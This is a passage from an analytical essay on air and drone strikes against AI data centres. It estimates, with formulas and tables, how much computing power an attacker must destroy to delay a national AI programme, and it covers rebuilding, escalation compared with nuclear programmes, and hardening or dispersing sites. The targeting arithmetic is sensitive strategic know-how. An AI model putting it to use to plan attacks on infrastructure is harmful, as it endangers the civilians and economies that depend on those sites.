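|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 39.9 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 25.2 |
| 3.3 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 17.2 |

Computing power is currently estimated to grow 3.3-fold a year, so each halving of a programme's computing power would set it back seven months. Destroying three-quarters, which is two halvings, would set it back 14 months.

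The formula may overstate the delay, because it assumes that losing chips slows the arrival of new ones in proportion. A strike on data centres does not damage the factories that make the chips, which may be in another country. If a programme's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the chips it will own in a year's time have not yet arrived. If new chips kept arriving on schedule, and the programme had somewhere to put them, its computing power after t years would be g^t − f times its level before the strike. It would regain that level after ln(1 + f) ÷ ln(g) years, or about six months even if it had lost 90%. A year after the strike, it would be about three months behind its original schedule.

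An attacker that wanted a long delay would therefore have to stop the growth as well as destroy what already existed. That would take a broader campaign or one that lasted years.

### What survives a strike

Yandex's customers who used the company's backup tools lost nothing. An AI developer that kept copies of its best model elsewhere could likewise lose a building and still have the model. It would need computing power to run the model and train the next one, but it would not have to start again.

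The chips may survive too. On 22 October the Associated Press quoted Mikhail Klimarev, who leads an internet freedom group, saying the strikes had set Russia "far behind in the AI race". Four days later Yandex announced that all three of its supercomputers were unharmed, had been moved to more secure locations and would go back to training language models (*Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, The Moscow Times, 2026). Yandex has an interest in playing down the damage, and the machines were not yet back online. But an attacker who judged the damage from pictures of burning buildings might have badly overestimated it.

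Researchers would probably survive in large numbers as well, since data centres employ few of them, and they would continue to find better methods. If algorithms improve so that the same result needs a times less computing each year, the delay becomes

t = ln(1 ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(a))

With a = 3, which is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for language models, the delay from losing half the chips falls from seven months to less than four. This assumes that researchers would make progress as fast as before, even with less computing power for their experiments. The assumption would be weakest in a laboratory where AI systems did most of the research, because with fewer chips it could run fewer of those systems.

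A government could also give the leading project priority over other users. If that project needed only a fifth of the country's AI computing power, the country could lose half its capacity and still supply the project in full by taking chips from banks, shops and smaller companies. The strike would then hurt those users but barely delay the project.

### What slows rebuilding

Chips are the most obvious bottleneck for a country that cannot make or freely buy them. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, an American design from 2020. Klimarev told Reuters that Russia has to import such equipment indirectly, at high cost, from sellers who are not afraid of sanctions. If Ukraine had destroyed the chips, Russia might have had to wait a long time for replacements. China would have a similar problem to the extent that it relies on foreign chips, so an attacker might combine a strike with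 tighter export controls.

Building a data centre is slow even in a rich country. Brookings says that securing electricity and a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, and that permits, component shortages and a lack of skilled workers add further delays. Several American states and counties are also considering or enforcing bans on new data centres. A government might remove many of these obstacles after an attack, but shortages of transformers and electricians would still slow rebuilding.

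The next table shows how the setback, in whole months, varies with these assumptions. Every row except the last uses a growth factor of 3.3.

| Assumption | 50% lost | 90% lost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 7 | 23 |
| Algorithms also improve threefold a year | 4 | 12 |
| New chips arrive on the old schedule | 4 | 6 |
| The project needs a fifth of the country's computing power and gets priority | 0, apart from the time to move the work | 7 |
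| No new capacity for six months, then normal growth | 13 | 29 |
| Growth falls to 1.5-fold a year | 21 | 68 |

In the third and last rows, the figure is the time needed to return to the pre-strike level. In the last row, the programme would also fall further behind its original schedule every month because it would be growing more slowly. Access to chips and power after the strike could therefore matter more than the initial damage.

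Delaney counts a campaign as effective if it causes a delay of at least six months. Under the basic formula, an attacker would have to destroy about 45% of the relevant computing power to cause that delay. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the attacker would have to destroy about 68%. Even Ukraine's five strikes, which disrupted daily life across Russia, destroyed far less than either share.

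An attacker that wanted a two-year delay and could destroy half the target's computing power with each strike would need four strikes under the basic formula and seven with the faster algorithms. Each strike would carry its own risk of war.

### AI and nuclear programmes as targets

AI programmes differ from nuclear ones in several ways, most of which make escalation more likely.

| Feature | Nuclear programme | AI programme | Effect on escalation |
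|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | A few specialised plants | A few leading sites, and many others that could take over some work | More likely, because a long delay needs a larger attack |
| Concealment | A state can bury or disguise a plant | Large sites are hard to hide, but copies of models are easy to hide | Less likely by mistake over a building, more likely over suspected copies |
| Ease of rebuilding | Usually years, often with foreign help | From months to several years, depending on chips and power | More likely, because the question of a second strike comes sooner |
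| Civilian and economic use | Little, apart from power stations | Often banking, payments and communications | More likely after a strike, though fear of a reply in kind may prevent one |
| Ownership | Usually the state | Mostly private companies, some with sites abroad | More likely to involve other countries, but a loss abroad may be easier to ignore |
| Certainty about the result | Poor without inspectors | Damage to buildings is visible, but the state of the models and chips is not | More likely, because the attacker may suspect that it failed |
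| Danger to people nearby | Radiation, if a reactor is running | Small staff and no radiation | Less likely |

An attacker might in future need fewer strikes to disable a large share of a country's computing power, because that power may be concentrated at fewer sites. Vogt and Kollars describe plans for enormous American campuses, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana. They warn that much economic activity could come to depend on a few dozen such places. Each strike would then do more damage to the economy, so the country would find it harder not to retaliate.

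The economic use of data centres increases the pressure to retaliate after a strike, but it also discourages countries from striking first. Millions of Russians noticed when Ukraine hit Yandex, whereas few Syrians knew that their country had a reactor. A government whose people cannot pay for food or call a taxi is under pressure to respond. But any country that leads in AI probably depends on its own data centres too, and Russia found out within weeks that treating such buildings as targets could lead to attacks on its own. The United States and China have even more to lose, which gives both a reason not to start such attacks.

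Data centres abroad could tempt an attacker. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build data centres for the most advanced AI in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. China might expect a milder American response to an attack there than to one in Texas, because it would not hit American soil. But the attack would involve a third country from the start, and that country might ask the United States to defend it. Brookings warns that relying on overseas sites could lead the United States to make new security commitments to host countries.

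Uncertainty about whether the strike worked may be the most dangerous difference, because the attacker could have very little time to resolve it. Iran would still have needed to turn its missing uranium into a weapon, but a surviving copy of a model could already be running somewhere else.

The low death toll is the main difference that favours restraint, although economic damage can also increase public support for retaliation.

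### Hardening, dispersal and relocation

Governments and companies have begun to protect their sites. Russia's digital ministry said in October that it was discussing the defence of data centres with the military, and an August decree allows the state to take over the management of poorly protected facilities. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said his country must plan for the worst case.

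Iran has specifically threatened the Stargate UAE campus, a planned AI site of about ten square miles. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the project is reportedly under review.

Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground sites, jamming and air defences among the ways to protect data centres, but says they may not reliably stop a long campaign by cheap drones or protect a site's power supply. Spreading work across many sites means no single strike can do much harm. It also slows training, because a large model is easier to train when the chips are close together.

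Whether such measures calm a rival depends partly on when they take effect. Suppose an attacker could destroy 90% of a programme's computing power today but only 30% once the owner had finished dispersing it. Under the basic formula, a strike now would delay the programme by 23 months, while a strike after dispersal would delay it by less than four. The attacker would then have a strong reason to strike before dispersal was complete, which is the danger Hendrycks and Khoja see in hardening.

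The attacks of 2026 may have reduced that danger. Before March, a government that put air defences around its data centres might have seemed to be preparing a bid for dominance. Now it can cite the attacks in the Gulf, Kyiv and Sasovo, so a rival has less reason to suspect another motive for protection against drones. If the review of the UAE campus led to several smaller sites, Iran's threats would be an obvious explanation. Deep bunkers reserved for training the most advanced models would still be alarming, because ordinary cloud services do not need them.

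It also matters whether the rival can still see the programme. Backups, spare capacity and air defences make a programme harder to stop but leave its size visible, while moving its machines in secret conceals its size. Yandex had good reason not to publish the new locations of its supercomputers during a war. If a leading American or Chinese developer moved its machines in the same way after a strike, the attacker would know that they had survived but not what they were being used for, and would have good reason to look for them.
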